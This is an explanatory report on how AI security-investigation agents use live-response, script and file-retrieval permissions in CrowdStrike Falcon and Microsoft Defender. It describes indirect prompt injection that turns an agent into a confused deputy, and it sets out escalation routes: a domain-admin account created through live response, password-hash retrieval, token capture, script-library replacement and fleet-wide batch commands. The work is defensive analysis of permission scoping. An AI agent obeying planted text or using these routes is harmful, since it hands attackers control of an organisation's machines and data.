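# Live-response and remote-script access held by AI agents in endpoint security platforms

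## What are live response and remote scripts, and why would an AI agent use them?

Live response is a remote command session that a security team opens on a computer through the security software already running there. Responders use it to look through files, list running programs, copy evidence off the machine and run scripts. Endpoint security platforms such as CrowdStrike Falcon and Microsoft Defender for Endpoint include it. Language-model agents that investigate security alerts can now do some of these things too, and an attacker may have written the data they read.

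### Recorded data and live sessions

Both platforms are examples of endpoint detection and response (EDR). An endpoint is a networked device such as a laptop, phone or server. In the memorandum *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*, Young (2021) told US agencies to adopt EDR and described it as continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data, combined with rules-based automated response and analysis.

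To monitor its machines, the organisation installs a program called a sensor on each one. The machines that run it make up the fleet. Sensors stream events to the vendor's cloud, where software that Microsoft describes as cloud security analytics turns them into detections and recommended responses. The security team reads the resulting alerts in a web console. Commands go from the console through the cloud to the sensor, which carries them out on the machine.

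Specialists call the stream of events telemetry. According to Microsoft, the Defender sensor collects information on processes (running programs), network activity, logins, and changes to files and to the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings. Microsoft stores this information for six months, so an analyst can go back to the start of an attack. But the company warns that the product does not log every operation, and the sensor limits how many identical events it records when they repeat rapidly. Telemetry may show that a program started at 9:14 and contacted a certain address. It usually won't include the settings file next to that program or what the program currently has in memory, so somebody has to look at the machine itself to see those.

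Microsoft describes live response as a remote shell connection, which gives the user a text prompt for typing commands and reading their output. CrowdStrike calls it Real Time Response (RTR). In CrowdStrike's *How to Remotely Remediate an Incident*, the responder starts from an alert, presses a button to connect to the machine, and can then list and stop processes, view network connections and edit the registry. On Windows, the session opens only if the machine belongs to a host group (a named set of machines) whose response policy has RTR switched on.

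Typing commands one at a time works well for investigating a single laptop. For longer or repeated jobs, responders use remote script execution, in which they send a script through the EDR platform and the sensor runs it. In one of Microsoft's training scenarios, an analyst reads an alert about a suspicious command, opens the affected device's page, and decides that a custom script is needed to collect more evidence. Scripts can also make repairs. The one in CrowdStrike's demonstration deletes an unwanted user account and a registry key that kept restarting a program. Scripts can also run on many machines. CrowdStrike's *Automate Response*, a page for software developers, advertises evidence collection and file repair across thousands of endpoints.

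File retrieval, the last of the three powers, copies a file from the machine to the EDR platform. Responders use it to collect event logs, malware samples for analysis, and memory dumps, which are snapshots of a computer's memory. Retrieval can do harm even though it leaves the original file in place, because the same command that fetches a malware sample can fetch a payroll spreadsheet or a file of passwords.

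### Why vendors hand this work to agents

Security teams receive more alerts than they can read. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes the resulting alert fatigue: analysts investigate only some alerts, staff leave, and real incidents go unnoticed. The other reason to use an agent is speed. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* puts the fastest criminal "breakout" time of 2025, from a first foothold to movement onto another machine, at 27 seconds, compared with minutes or hours for a manual investigation. The page advertises CrowdStrike's own agents, and the fastest case is not typical, but even the average breakout time that CrowdStrike gives its developers, under 30 minutes, leaves little time for an alert to wait in a queue.

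An investigation agent is a language model that examines alerts by calling tools in a loop. Willison (2025) defines agents in general similarly, and Anthropic describes the simplest version as a program that alternates between calls to the model and calls to tools. A tool call is a structured request, such as "list the processes on this machine". Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the output to the model's input. The model then produces either another request or a final report.

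Eilertsen and colleagues built a constrained version in which a model receives an alert and a summary of the available logs, then chooses up to four prepared queries and a keyword search. A second call to the model condenses the results. A third call either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or repeats the process, at most once. The models judged alerts far more accurately with this procedure than without it.

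Agents with more freedom are good at finding evidence but worse at discarding what doesn't belong. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 74 attack scenarios hidden among the everyday records of two simulated companies. The agents reported 82% to 88% of the true traces of an attack, such as addresses and domains, but only 61% to 72% of the traces they reported were genuine. An analyst can strike false traces from a written report, but an agent that can also delete files might act on them, which could cause harm even with no attacker involved.

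Both groups gave their agents only recorded data, which is enough for a great many alerts. The argument for live access is based on the other alerts, where the answer is in a file or running process that the sensor never copied.

### How an agent reaches a machine

Most agents need software to connect the model to the security platform. An MCP server does this by offering tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a small MCP server with five tools, four for searching and summarising alerts and security events and one for looking up machines. The standard has spread widely. In July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software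 kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design of that control to whoever builds the application.

The agent's permissions on the server depend on its credential, the digital key that its software presents to the security platform. An API scope is a permission attached to that key that states which functions the agent may call. CrowdStrike publishes an MCP server for Falcon, and CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response* lists a scope beside each tool. Listing processes on a machine requires the scope "Real time response: READ". A scope permits a call regardless of why the agent makes it, which becomes important once somebody else can influence the agent.

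An agent can also act on machines without opening a shell by starting a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) workflow, a stored sequence of automated actions that a person, an event or an agent can start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that these platforms apply predefined "playbooks" when specific security events occur, and warns that a badly configured one may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. Some workflows contain RTR scripts, and CrowdStrike offers developers a sample that combines workflows and scripts to patch, upload and remove files. An agent with permission to start such a workflow can therefore change a machine even if it has no tool for running scripts.

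### One investigation from alert to clean-up

Suppose an alert reports that an unrecognised program starts at every login on a laptop in the accounts department. This example is invented, but the commands in brackets are CrowdStrike's.

| Step | What the agent does | Effect on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the alert and searches the telemetry for the program's first appearance and its network connections | None: the data is already in the cloud |
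| 2 | Opens a live session and lists processes (`ps`); the program is running | Reads only |
| 3 | Computes the file's hash (`filehash`), a fingerprint of its contents, and finds no match among known malware | Reads only |
| 4 | Reads a settings file in the same folder (`cat`), which lists advertising servers | Reads only |
| 5 | Requests a copy of the program (`get`) for analysis | Reads only, but a copy leaves the laptop |
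| 6 | Writes a script to stop the program, remove its login entry and delete the file, and submits it to an analyst | None: the script is still only text |
| 7 | Runs the script once the analyst agrees | **Changes the laptop** |

The copy turns out to be a free document converter that came with an advertising program, and the analyst closes the alert. The first six steps did not change the laptop's files or settings, though the platform recorded the session and its commands. The pause before the seventh step is an approval gate, where an agent's action waits for a person's consent.

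Some changes to a machine don't require a script. According to an older copy of Microsoft's manual, *Investigate entities on devices using live response*, the built-in command `remediate` can delete a file or a registry entry, remove a scheduled task, or stop a process and delete the program behind it. On Windows, the `undo` command restores what `remediate` removed. Microsoft lists no equivalent for scripts, whose effects depend on what their author wrote. Cancelling a command in Microsoft's console does not stop it on the device, so a deletion already under way may continue.

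### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

The fourth step changed nothing on the laptop, but it gave the model the contents of a file written by a stranger. If the program's author had added a sentence addressed to AI investigators, the model would have read that too. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that a model reads, and the model follows them. An agent that an attacker steers this way is a hijacked agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. An investigation agent routinely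 reads text that an attacker could have written, because file names, log entries and command lines can all contain it.

A much older problem in computer security explains why this matters so much more for an agent that holds tools. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes it through a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write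 in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. Hardy attributes the fault to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler held both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy rejects the idea of having the compiler check for forbidden file names, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some customers might have legitimate reasons to write there. He also observes that the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only later, when somebody granted the licence.

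In an EDR platform, the agent takes the compiler's place, and its API scopes take the place of the licence. The attacker takes the customer's place, but supplies text in a file instead of a file name. For example, someone who cannot log in to the security console can plant an instruction on one laptop. The agent reads it and makes a tool call, which the platform carries out because the agent's credential is valid. If that credential covers the whole fleet, the call can target any machine in it, including a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and logins for a Windows network. Hardy's remark about the licence also applies here, because an agent that was harmless when it could only search telemetry becomes a different risk when an administrator adds a scope for running scripts, even though the agent itself has not changed.

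The agent's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics through one capability and the debugging output through another, which the customer would have to supply. This works because a programmer knows which line of code does which job. A language model has no such clear division, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk designers can reduce but not remove.

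The principle can still be applied outside the model, by having the platform issue the agent a permission that works only on the machine named in the alert. CrowdStrike's MCP server returns a session identifier when an agent connects to a machine, but the MCP specification treats such identifiers as names rather than permissions and tells servers to check the caller's authority on every call. The authority still comes from the credential, as the compiler's came from its licence. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who confuses the model can do anything that direct access to its tools would allow.

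## What can CrowdStrike and Microsoft live response do, and who may use it?

What a hijacked agent could do depends on how each platform divides its permissions. CrowdStrike sorts live-response commands into three levels, and Microsoft sorts them into two. A person gets a level through a role, and a program gets access through a permission on its credential. The levels don't match across platforms. For example, copying a file off a machine requires CrowdStrike's middle level but only Microsoft's lower one.

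### CrowdStrike's three levels

CrowdStrike's Real Time Response (RTR) has three roles, which the blog post *RTR using Falcon Crowdstrike* (2020) lists as Read Only Analyst, Active Responder and Administrator. Each role can also do everything the previous one can. An agent that connects through CrowdStrike's API has scopes with the same three levels instead of a role.

Read-only commands need the scope "Real time response: READ", which also lets the agent open a session. These commands list folders, running processes and network connections, query the registry, show event logs and compute file hashes. The `cat` command prints a file's contents, and `env` prints environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to programs. These variables sometimes include passwords.

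Active-responder commands need the "Real time response: WRITE" permission. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference for CrowdStrike's Ruby programming kit, lists them all. Active responders can retrieve files with `get`, and can also copy, move, encrypt or delete them. They can stop processes, edit the registry, dump memory, install updates, shut the machine down and run scripts with `runscript`.

Administrators need the "Real time response (admin): WRITE" permission. They can place a file on a machine with `put` and start a program with `run`. They can also upload, replace or delete the stored scripts and files, according to CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response Admin*.

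The middle level, WRITE, is very broad. In the laptop investigation described earlier, the agent needed only READ until it retrieved a copy of the program, which required WRITE. CrowdStrike lists no narrower scope for retrieval alone, so a credential that can fetch a malware sample can also delete files and shut down the machine.

### Switches in the response policy

Having the right scope isn't enough, because the machine's response policy must also allow the command. Each policy covers one operating system and applies to the host groups that an administrator attaches to it. CrowdStrike's *response_policy* describes a main switch for RTR, followed by separate switches for the more sensitive functions:

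- running custom scripts
- retrieving files from the machine
- sending files to the machine
- running any program on it
- sending a file and running it with a single command (Windows and Mac)
- dumping the memory of one process, or of the whole machine (Windows)
- running scripts from CrowdStrike's own library (Windows, and only if custom scripts are on)

CrowdStrike's sample policy for production machines allows custom scripts, file retrieval and file upload, but turns off program execution and memory dumps. Turning off program execution restricts less than it appears to, because a custom script can also start programs.

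The list has no switch for deleting files, stopping processes, editing the registry or shutting a machine down, so a credential with WRITE can do all of these once RTR is on. To prevent this, an organisation has to withhold that scope or turn RTR off for the host group. It also has to be careful with a separate scope, "Response Policies: WRITE", because an agent that holds it could turn the switches back on.

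### When an active responder may run a script

Published descriptions differ on whether running a script requires administrator rights. CrowdStrike's *RTR Scripts*, a guide for Falcon app developers, puts script execution at the administrator level. Cisco, whose automation software can send commands to Falcon, also says that `runscript` needs administrative permissions. But the guide's sample script, which collects evidence from Windows machines, is set to the active-responder level, and the code of CrowdStrike's module on PowerShell Gallery accepts `runscript` with the ordinary WRITE scope.

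Each stored CrowdStrike script has a sharing setting that determines who can run it. According to CrowdStrike's *rtr_script*, only its creator can run a "private" script, only administrators can run a "group" script, and both administrators and active responders can run a "public" script. An active responder without administrator rights can therefore run a stored script if someone with administrator rights has made it public and the machine's response policy allows custom scripts.

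Automox, which makes software for managing updates, relies on this arrangement. Its setup program needs the administrator scope to upload installation scripts to Falcon. After that, anyone with the Active Responder role and any program with the ordinary WRITE scope can run them. Automox advises customers to remove the upload permission afterwards.

Cisco's statement is correct for a "group" script, which is the default in CrowdStrike's sample program *falcon_rtr_admin_create_and_run_script* (2025). This may be why the stricter description is so common.

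The power of an agent with WRITE depends largely on which scripts the organisation has made public. A script that only collects event logs adds little, but one that runs any command passed to it gives the agent close to administrator access, even though the agent can't edit the script. The sharing settings apply to stored scripts, but `runscript` can also take script text directly in the command. An administrator who intends WRITE to mean "approved scripts only" should test whether Falcon refuses such text from an active responder.

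### Microsoft's basic and advanced commands

Microsoft's manual divides live-response commands into basic and advanced. The basic commands list processes, services, drivers, scheduled tasks and network connections. They also show registry values, find files by name and download them. Several of these work only on Windows. The advanced commands run scripts from a shared library, place files on the device, delete items with `remediate` and restore them with `undo`. On a Mac, a user with advanced access can also cut the device off from the network.

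Microsoft now classes file download as a basic live-response command. The command table in the current manual lists `getfile` as basic, and *Create and manage roles for role-based access control* also places downloads from a live session under basic commands. In the newer permission system, Microsoft defines "Basic live response" as starting a session, downloading files and performing read-only actions. Older Microsoft training material lists file download as an advanced command, and one sentence in the current manual also gives that impression by naming downloads among the things that advanced commands add.

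The older answer was probably right when Microsoft wrote it. Microsoft later created a separate permission called File collection and explained that analysts would no longer need advanced live response just to download files. The roles page still lists one kind of download as advanced, but that is a download from the portal's page about a file, outside any live session. Withholding the advanced level will therefore not keep files from leaving an organisation's machines.

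An administrator gives the people in a role access to devices by assigning the role a device group, Microsoft's counterpart to a host group. But Appel, who has deployed Defender in many large organisations, points out that every script in the script library is available to all users and for all machines. A cleanup script written for a few test laptops is therefore also available to a responder working on a payroll server.

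Adding scripts to Microsoft Defender's live response library used to require a live session and the "Manage Security Settings" permission. In February 2026, Microsoft introduced a page for managing the library outside sessions. *Introducing library management in Microsoft Defender* (amibarayev, 2026) describes the page as a way to prepare scripts before an incident. Uploading through it doesn't require "Manage Security Settings", so restricting that permission no longer controls who can add scripts.

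### Settings that cover the whole organisation

Neither level works until an administrator turns on live response for the tenant, which is the organisation's own instance of Microsoft's cloud service. Servers have a separate setting, which Microsoft recommends turning on. Leaving it off prevents live response on the organisation's domain controllers, but also removes a quick way to investigate an attack on them.

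Another setting allows unsigned scripts. A digital signature identifies a script's publisher and makes later changes detectable. While the setting is off, Defender blocks PowerShell scripts that lack a valid signature, and Microsoft warns that turning it on may increase exposure to threats. The check applies only to PowerShell, not to the Bash scripts that Defender can run on Macs and Linux machines. A valid signature also doesn't show that a script is appropriate for a particular device.

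### What a program can do through Microsoft's API

A program can use live response without opening the console if it has the `Machine.LiveResponse` application permission. Microsoft's *Run live response commands on a device* lists three commands the program can run: `PutFile`, `RunScript` and `GetFile`. The permission's display name is "Run live response on a specific machine", but it isn't tied to one machine, and the program names the machine in each call.

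The basic and advanced levels don't apply here, so a program that only needs to fetch a single log file must hold the same permission as one that runs scripts. Microsoft's sample request runs a stored script that saves a program's memory to a file, then downloads that file.

Microsoft does separate running scripts from adding them. A program with only `Machine.LiveResponse` can run scripts already in the library and pass them its own arguments, but adding scripts falls under another application permission, `Library.Manage`. As with CrowdStrike's public scripts, what the program can do depends on what the library contains.

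| Action | CrowdStrike level | CrowdStrike policy switch | Microsoft level in the console | Microsoft application permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List processes | Read-only | RTR | Basic | No direct command |
| Print a file's contents | Read-only | RTR | No direct command | No direct command |
| Copy a file off the machine | Active responder | File retrieval | Basic | `Machine.LiveResponse` |
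| Delete a file or stop a process | Active responder | RTR | Advanced | `Machine.LiveResponse`, through a script |
| Dump memory | Active responder | Memory dumps | Advanced, through a script | `Machine.LiveResponse`, through a script |
| Run a stored script | Active responder if public, otherwise administrator or creator | Custom scripts | Advanced | `Machine.LiveResponse` |
| Put a file on the machine | Administrator | File upload | Advanced | `Machine.LiveResponse` |
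| Start a program directly | Administrator | Program execution | No direct command | No direct command |
| Add a script to the library | Administrator | None | Library page, or "Manage Security Settings" in a session | `Library.Manage` |

### Limits on sessions and calls

Microsoft allows an organisation up to 50 live-response sessions at a time, up from 25 in an earlier version of its manual. One user can start up to five at once, and a device can be in only one session at a time. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Most commands time out after ten minutes, but the limit is 30 minutes for finding a file, downloading a file or running a script in the console.

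The API has the same limit of 50 sessions and accepts ten calls a minute. One call can contain several commands, and if one fails, Defender skips the rest. Administrators can choose how far Defender may go in fixing problems on its own, and the API can't reach machines in a device group unless someone has set at least the minimum level for that group. An organisation that wants to automate live response may therefore have to permit some automatic repairs.

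An RTR session expires sooner, after five minutes without activity, although CrowdStrike lets the user or program refresh it.

Both platforms can queue commands for an offline machine. Microsoft's API keeps a request for up to two hours. CrowdStrike queues commands when the caller asks for it, and its *public/psf-real-time-response.ps1* gives a default expiry of seven days. A CrowdStrike command that an agent sends on Monday could therefore run on Friday, when an employee opens a laptop that has been offline all week. The analyst may have closed the alert by then, so closing an investigation should include checking the queue for commands that are no longer needed.

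### What the platforms record

CrowdStrike's audit records show who used RTR, when, on which machine, and which commands Falcon recorded. According to the training company Cybrary, they also include the session length and the files the user retrieved. A program can normally see only the sessions that its own credential created. It needs a separate audit scope to see everyone's sessions. This scope is useful for a monitoring program that should be able to read the records but not change machines.

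Falcon also keeps a history for each stored script, with its creator, last editor and a hash of its text. A reviewer can check whether the script has changed since the team approved it by comparing that hash with the approved version's hash.

Microsoft's console shows who started a session, when, and how long it lasted. Its command log contains each full command line, with its duration, status, input and output. For sessions that a program starts, Appel recommends the Action Center, the portal's history of response actions. There, an analyst can filter by the submitter's name and see every command. The device also keeps records, including an event log for the live-response program and a transcript of each PowerShell script's output.

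Analysts can also look up changes to the unsigned-script setting with a ready-made query, KQL Search's *List Live Response Unsigned Script Setting Changes*. However, the Microsoft API that lists machine actions omits sessions that a person starts from the device's page, so a monitoring tool that relies on it alone would miss them.

These records can be used to reconstruct what happened on a machine, but they identify an account or credential, so an agent that uses an analyst's account will look like that analyst. They also don't show which text led the agent to issue a command. To trace that, the organisation has to keep the agent's own record of what it read.

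### What "read-only" leaves open

In both products, "read-only" means that the commands are meant to leave the machine as it was. Information can still leave the machine.

CrowdStrike's read-only level excludes file retrieval, memory dumps, scripts and direct changes to files, processes or the registry. But an agent can still read password lists and many private keys with `cat`, because they are plain text, without using `get` to retrieve the files. Read-only access can also slightly change the machine, because the read-only commands in CrowdStrike's PowerShell module include backing up and exporting event logs, and a backup normally creates a new file.

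Microsoft's basic level is nearly the reverse. It has no command for displaying a file's contents, but `getfile` can download a file of up to 3 gigabytes. Red Canary, which monitors customers' security alerts, tells them that basic actions are read-only and don't affect the machine, although they include downloads.

Microsoft's API has no read-only form of live response, although some of its permissions have "read" in their names. One of them, `Machine.Read.All`, is displayed as "Read all machine profiles". In an older version of Microsoft's *Get live response results*, this permission was enough for a program to download the results of live-response commands, which can include files that someone else's session collected.

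## Why do these permissions amount to running code on every machine?

A team that lets an agent run scripts usually has one suspicious laptop in mind, but the permission may cover every computer the organisation manages. The argument that it amounts to running code on all of them has five parts:

1. The sensor runs with the highest privileges on its machine.
2. Organisations install it almost everywhere.
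3. One credential can address many machines.
4. Commands arrive through a channel that the machines already trust.
5. Some of those machines control others.

All five hold for many organisations, though each has exceptions. The most important of the five is that some machines control others, because reaching one of those machines can make up for gaps elsewhere.

### Full control of a single machine

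An EDR sensor couldn't detect much from an ordinary user account. *EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, 2025) explains that EDR programs often run with the operating system's highest privileges. Part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor memory, network connections and every program that starts.

Microsoft runs responders' scripts with no fewer privileges than the sensor has, although a vendor could restrict them. According to *Abuse and Detection of M365D Live Response for privilege escalation*, an article based on tests from March 2023, Defender runs live-response scripts on Windows as Local System, an account that Windows uses for its own services. This account can change almost anything on the machine, whoever is logged in. A responder who has no account on a server can therefore run a script there with more power than most of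 the server's users have. CrowdStrike's demonstration script, which deletes a user account, also needs administrator rights.

The number of machines with a sensor is harder to estimate. Alachkar and colleagues describe EDR as widespread in large organisations but don't estimate what share of their machines it covers. Security teams have a strong reason to cover every machine, since an attacker can work unobserved on any they leave out, but some gaps remain. Microsoft's list of systems that support live response includes Windows, macOS and Linux but not phones, and Windows 10 machines need version 1709 or later. Printers and factory equipment often can't run a sensor at all.

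The machines are also unlikely to block a command. The sensor is signed software from a known company, and its drivers have passed Microsoft's certification. In Defender, a Windows notification service helps open the live-response connection, and the sensor then starts a second program to carry out the commands. The traffic goes to the vendor's cloud, and the organisation has to allow that connection for the sensor to work. Someone who controls live response therefore doesn't have to bring in tools or open a connection that security software might block, as an attacker breaking into a network usually does.

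In the March 2023 tests, Defender recorded the live-response activity in the device's timeline, along with the programs that the script started, even though the command was trusted. But one test script finished in less than three seconds, so an analyst reading the timeline would have learned about it only after it had run.

### Batch sessions and queued commands

CrowdStrike lets a program open a single session, called a batch session, on a list of machines and send one command to all of them or only some. The program can also add machines to an existing batch. RubyDoc's *Method*, a reference page for an older version of CrowdStrike's Ruby programming kit, gives a maximum of 10,000 machines per batch.

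CrowdStrike offers batch versions of its read-only, active-responder and administrator commands, and of file retrieval. The permission level therefore determines what a program can do to each machine, but not how many machines it can act on. CrowdStrike's PowerShell module makes this even easier for administrators, with a function that takes a host group's identifier, uploads a program and runs it on the group's machines.

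Falcon's queue for offline machines also works with batch sessions, so laptops that are switched off can receive the command later. CrowdStrike says that adding commands to a queued session extends its default seven-day deadline.

The queue isn't fully reliable. In a GitHub discussion titled *Queued Sessions remain in PENDING state*, a developer using CrowdStrike's sample script reported that most test sessions were still waiting days after the machines came back online. A reply suggested that the developer may have sent the commands too soon after shutting the machines down, when Falcon still tries to deliver commands immediately and they time out. An attacker therefore couldn't count on every queued command running, though a defender would still have to allow for a waiting command running later.

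Microsoft now queues a request for an offline machine for two hours, down from up to three days in an earlier version of its API manual.

### Defender's shared script library

Defender's live-response API has no batch session, so a program has to make a thousand calls to reach a thousand machines. But it only has to upload the script once, because all the tenant's machines share one script library.

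A shared script library is a second route to many machines. Microsoft lets a person uploading a file overwrite one with the same name. If somebody replaces a script that responders use every day, the new version will run under the responders' names on whichever machines they investigate next, and the person who replaced it never has to open a session. CrowdStrike also lets administrators replace stored scripts, so its public scripts carry a similar risk.

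Microsoft requires separate permissions for running scripts and adding them to the library, but a single product may ask for both. Akto, a company that sells security controls for AI agents, asks its customers for `Machine.LiveResponse` and `Library.Manage` so that its software can upload its own scripts to Defender and run them on employees' machines. This is a legitimate way to install software, but anyone who stole Akto's credential from a customer could upload and run a different script.

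### Why a domain controller matters more

An attacker with full control of an ordinary server can get at its files and programs. If the server is a domain controller, the attacker can also run a script that changes access permissions on all the other machines in the network. A permission that an administrator granted for investigating endpoints can therefore lead to control of the network.

*Abuse and Detection of M365D Live Response for privilege escalation* demonstrates this on a test network. A short script, run on a domain controller through live response with an ordinary responder's permission, created a new account and added it to the group of domain administrators. Members of that group can manage every machine in the domain, so the new account's authority extended far beyond Defender.

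The demonstration required the organisation to allow live response on servers, and either to allow unsigned scripts or to have a suitable signed one. The script also had to be in the library, so a program without `Library.Manage` would have had to find a suitable one already there.

File retrieval has fewer preconditions. The author also used `getfile` to copy the domain controller's account database, which contains password hashes. These are scrambled versions of passwords, and an attacker may be able to use them to recover the originals or impersonate their owners. Because `getfile` needs only the basic level, an account with a role created for collecting evidence could retrieve some of the organisation's most sensitive data without running a script. The copy goes to Defender first, so an outside attacker would still need a way to get it from there.

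Leaving domain controllers out of live response still leaves their administrators' computers exposed. In a second test, the author used live response on an administrator's workstation to capture a digital token that Microsoft's cloud accepted as proof of the administrator's identity. A company with all its accounts in the cloud and no domain controllers would also be vulnerable to this attack.

The article concludes that organisations should treat anyone with unrestricted live-response permissions, including programs that hold the API permissions, as part of "Tier 0", the small set of accounts and machines that control everything else. This seems right, since in the tests those permissions gave their holder the powers of a domain administrator. An agent with unrestricted script access would then need the same protection as the company's most senior IT staff, even if its job was to sort routine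 alerts.

### Counting the machines in a company of 5,000

Suppose a haulage company has sensors on 5,000 machines: 4,400 laptops and desktops, 588 ordinary servers and 12 domain controllers. Twenty of the laptops belong to IT administrators. One morning, 900 laptops are switched off. The company allows live response on every machine, and its AI agent has a credential that lets it run scripts.

In Falcon, without further limits, one batch session can include all 5,000 machines. A single command goes to the 4,100 that are online, including the 12 domain controllers. The other 900 can receive it when they are switched on, if the queue works as intended.

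The same attack takes longer through Defender's API. At ten calls a minute, 5,000 calls take at least 500 minutes, or 8 hours and 20 minutes. If each script runs for ten minutes, the limit of 50 simultaneous sessions reduces the rate to five machines a minute, and the attack takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. The rate limit protects the fleet quite well because it gives the security team hours to notice. But it gives almost no protection to the 12 domain controllers, which matter most, because a program can make the 12 calls needed to reach them in under two minutes.

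Limiting the agent to one session at a time slows it down, but it can still choose any machine in the fleet. A tool in CrowdStrike's MCP server works this way, opening a session on a single machine with each call. If every session lasts one minute and all the machines are online, the agent can visit the domain controllers in 12 minutes, 480 machines in eight hours, and all 5,000 in about three and a half days.

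Host groups can reduce the number of machines the credential reaches. If the company switches RTR on only for laptops and desktops, the credential reaches 4,400 machines and no domain controllers. These include the 20 administrators' laptops, which the company should also exclude, leaving 4,380. Restricting RTR to a group for one department might leave 300. But a response policy also applies to human responders, who would lose live response on the excluded machines.

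Device groups in Defender limit only some agents. They restrict which machines a person can reach, so they can also restrict a program that acts on behalf of a signed-in user, which Microsoft calls delegated permission. D3 Security's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a guide to connecting D3's automation software to Defender, says the user must have access to the device under the device-group settings. A program with an application permission acts as itself, so there is no user whose device groups could restrict it. For the haulage company, using an application permission instead of a delegated one could extend the agent's reach from 300 machines to 5,000.

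| Limit on the credential | Machines it can reach | Domain controllers it can reach | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, using a Falcon batch session | 5,000 | 12 | Minutes for the 4,100 online |
| None, using Defender's API | 5,000 | 12 | At least 8 hours 20 minutes; under 2 minutes for the domain controllers |
| One session at a time, on any machine | 5,000 | 12 | About 3.5 days; 12 minutes for the domain controllers |
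| Laptops and desktops only | 4,400 | None directly | Minutes with a Falcon batch session |
| Laptops and desktops, except administrators' | 4,380 | None directly | Minutes with a Falcon batch session |
| One department | 300 | None directly | Minutes with a Falcon batch session |
| Only the machine named in the alert | 1 | None, unless the alert concerns one | One session |

The table counts only machines that the credential can reach directly. If an attacker uses one domain controller to create an administrator account, that account can reach the other Windows machines in the domain through the company's normal administration tools. Neither Defender's rate limits nor a rule limiting the agent to one session applies to those tools.

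### When "fleet-wide" is an exaggeration

A read-only credential can open a batch session on all 5,000 machines but can't run a script on any of them, so it doesn't amount to fleet-wide code execution. It still lets the holder read data on every machine, which can expose passwords that may lead to other access.

Settings can also block access to whole classes of machine. If the haulage company used Defender and left live response for servers off, a credential could not be used to reach 600 machines, including every domain controller, through live response. With Falcon, the company could get a similar result by switching off RTR for its servers. An attacker might still change these settings, but would need another permission.

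A fleet with several operating systems is harder to attack with one command. A script written for Windows generally won't work on a Mac, and CrowdStrike's response policies cover each operating system separately. To affect the whole fleet, an attacker would need several scripts and depend on several policies. At a company that runs mainly on Windows, though, one script and one policy would be enough to do most of the damage.

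A powerful API permission may also do nothing by itself. Akto warns its customers that live response requires a suitable Defender licence and further configuration. "Fleet-wide execution" is accurate only if the credential can run scripts, the organisation allows live response on nearly all its machines, and it hasn't restricted the credential to some of them. An administrator can check these conditions before giving an agent access.

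### What attackers have done with similar tools

Attackers have used several kinds of management software to run commands on other people's machines. The tools in the cases below resemble live response in some ways, but none of the cases involves a hijacked agent.

The closest technical parallel is a laboratory study by Alachkar and colleagues, most of them at Delft University of Technology. They examined what would happen if an attacker installed an EDR product on a victim's machine and controlled it from the attacker's own console. They tested Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Elastic Defend, Sophos EDR and Trend Micro Apex One on a small network of Windows 11 machines with a domain controller. They used each product in turn as the company's legitimate EDR and as the attacker's.

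In every test, the attacker's product ran undetected alongside the company's. The researchers could run commands through the attacker's response console, move files in both directions and collect information about the machine. They could also cut the machine off from the network, which stopped the company's EDR from reporting to the company's security team. They did all this with the products' ordinary features, without needing a flaw in any of them.

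The study supports the claims about privilege and trust, but not the claim about reach. The attacker first had to install the second EDR on each machine, either with administrator rights or by tricking a user. A hijacked AI agent would start with a sensor already installed across the company's fleet. CrowdStrike's product wasn't among the four, although it has the same general design.

In July 2021, criminals sent out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, by exploiting flaws in Kaseya VSA. IT contractors use this program to manage their customers' computers, and Kaseya estimated that the attack affected between 800 and 1,500 businesses. VSA isn't an EDR product, and the attackers broke into it instead of using a valid credential. But the businesses' computers ran the ransomware because it came from software that their administrators had installed to run commands,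 and they would run a script from an EDR console for the same reason.

In a later case, attackers needed only a valid login. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, CrowdStrike observed the criminal group Scattered Spider using stolen credentials to enter a victim's cloud management system in May 2024. The group then ran commands on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, through the management agent that the cloud provider had installed on it. It created a new user on the machine and looked for domain controllers. The known activity involved only one machine, so the case is evidence that attackers value this kind of access, but not that they have used it across a fleet. The approach probably wasn't limited to this case, since CrowdStrike (2024) included a case study about attackers who move between cloud management systems and the machines those systems host.

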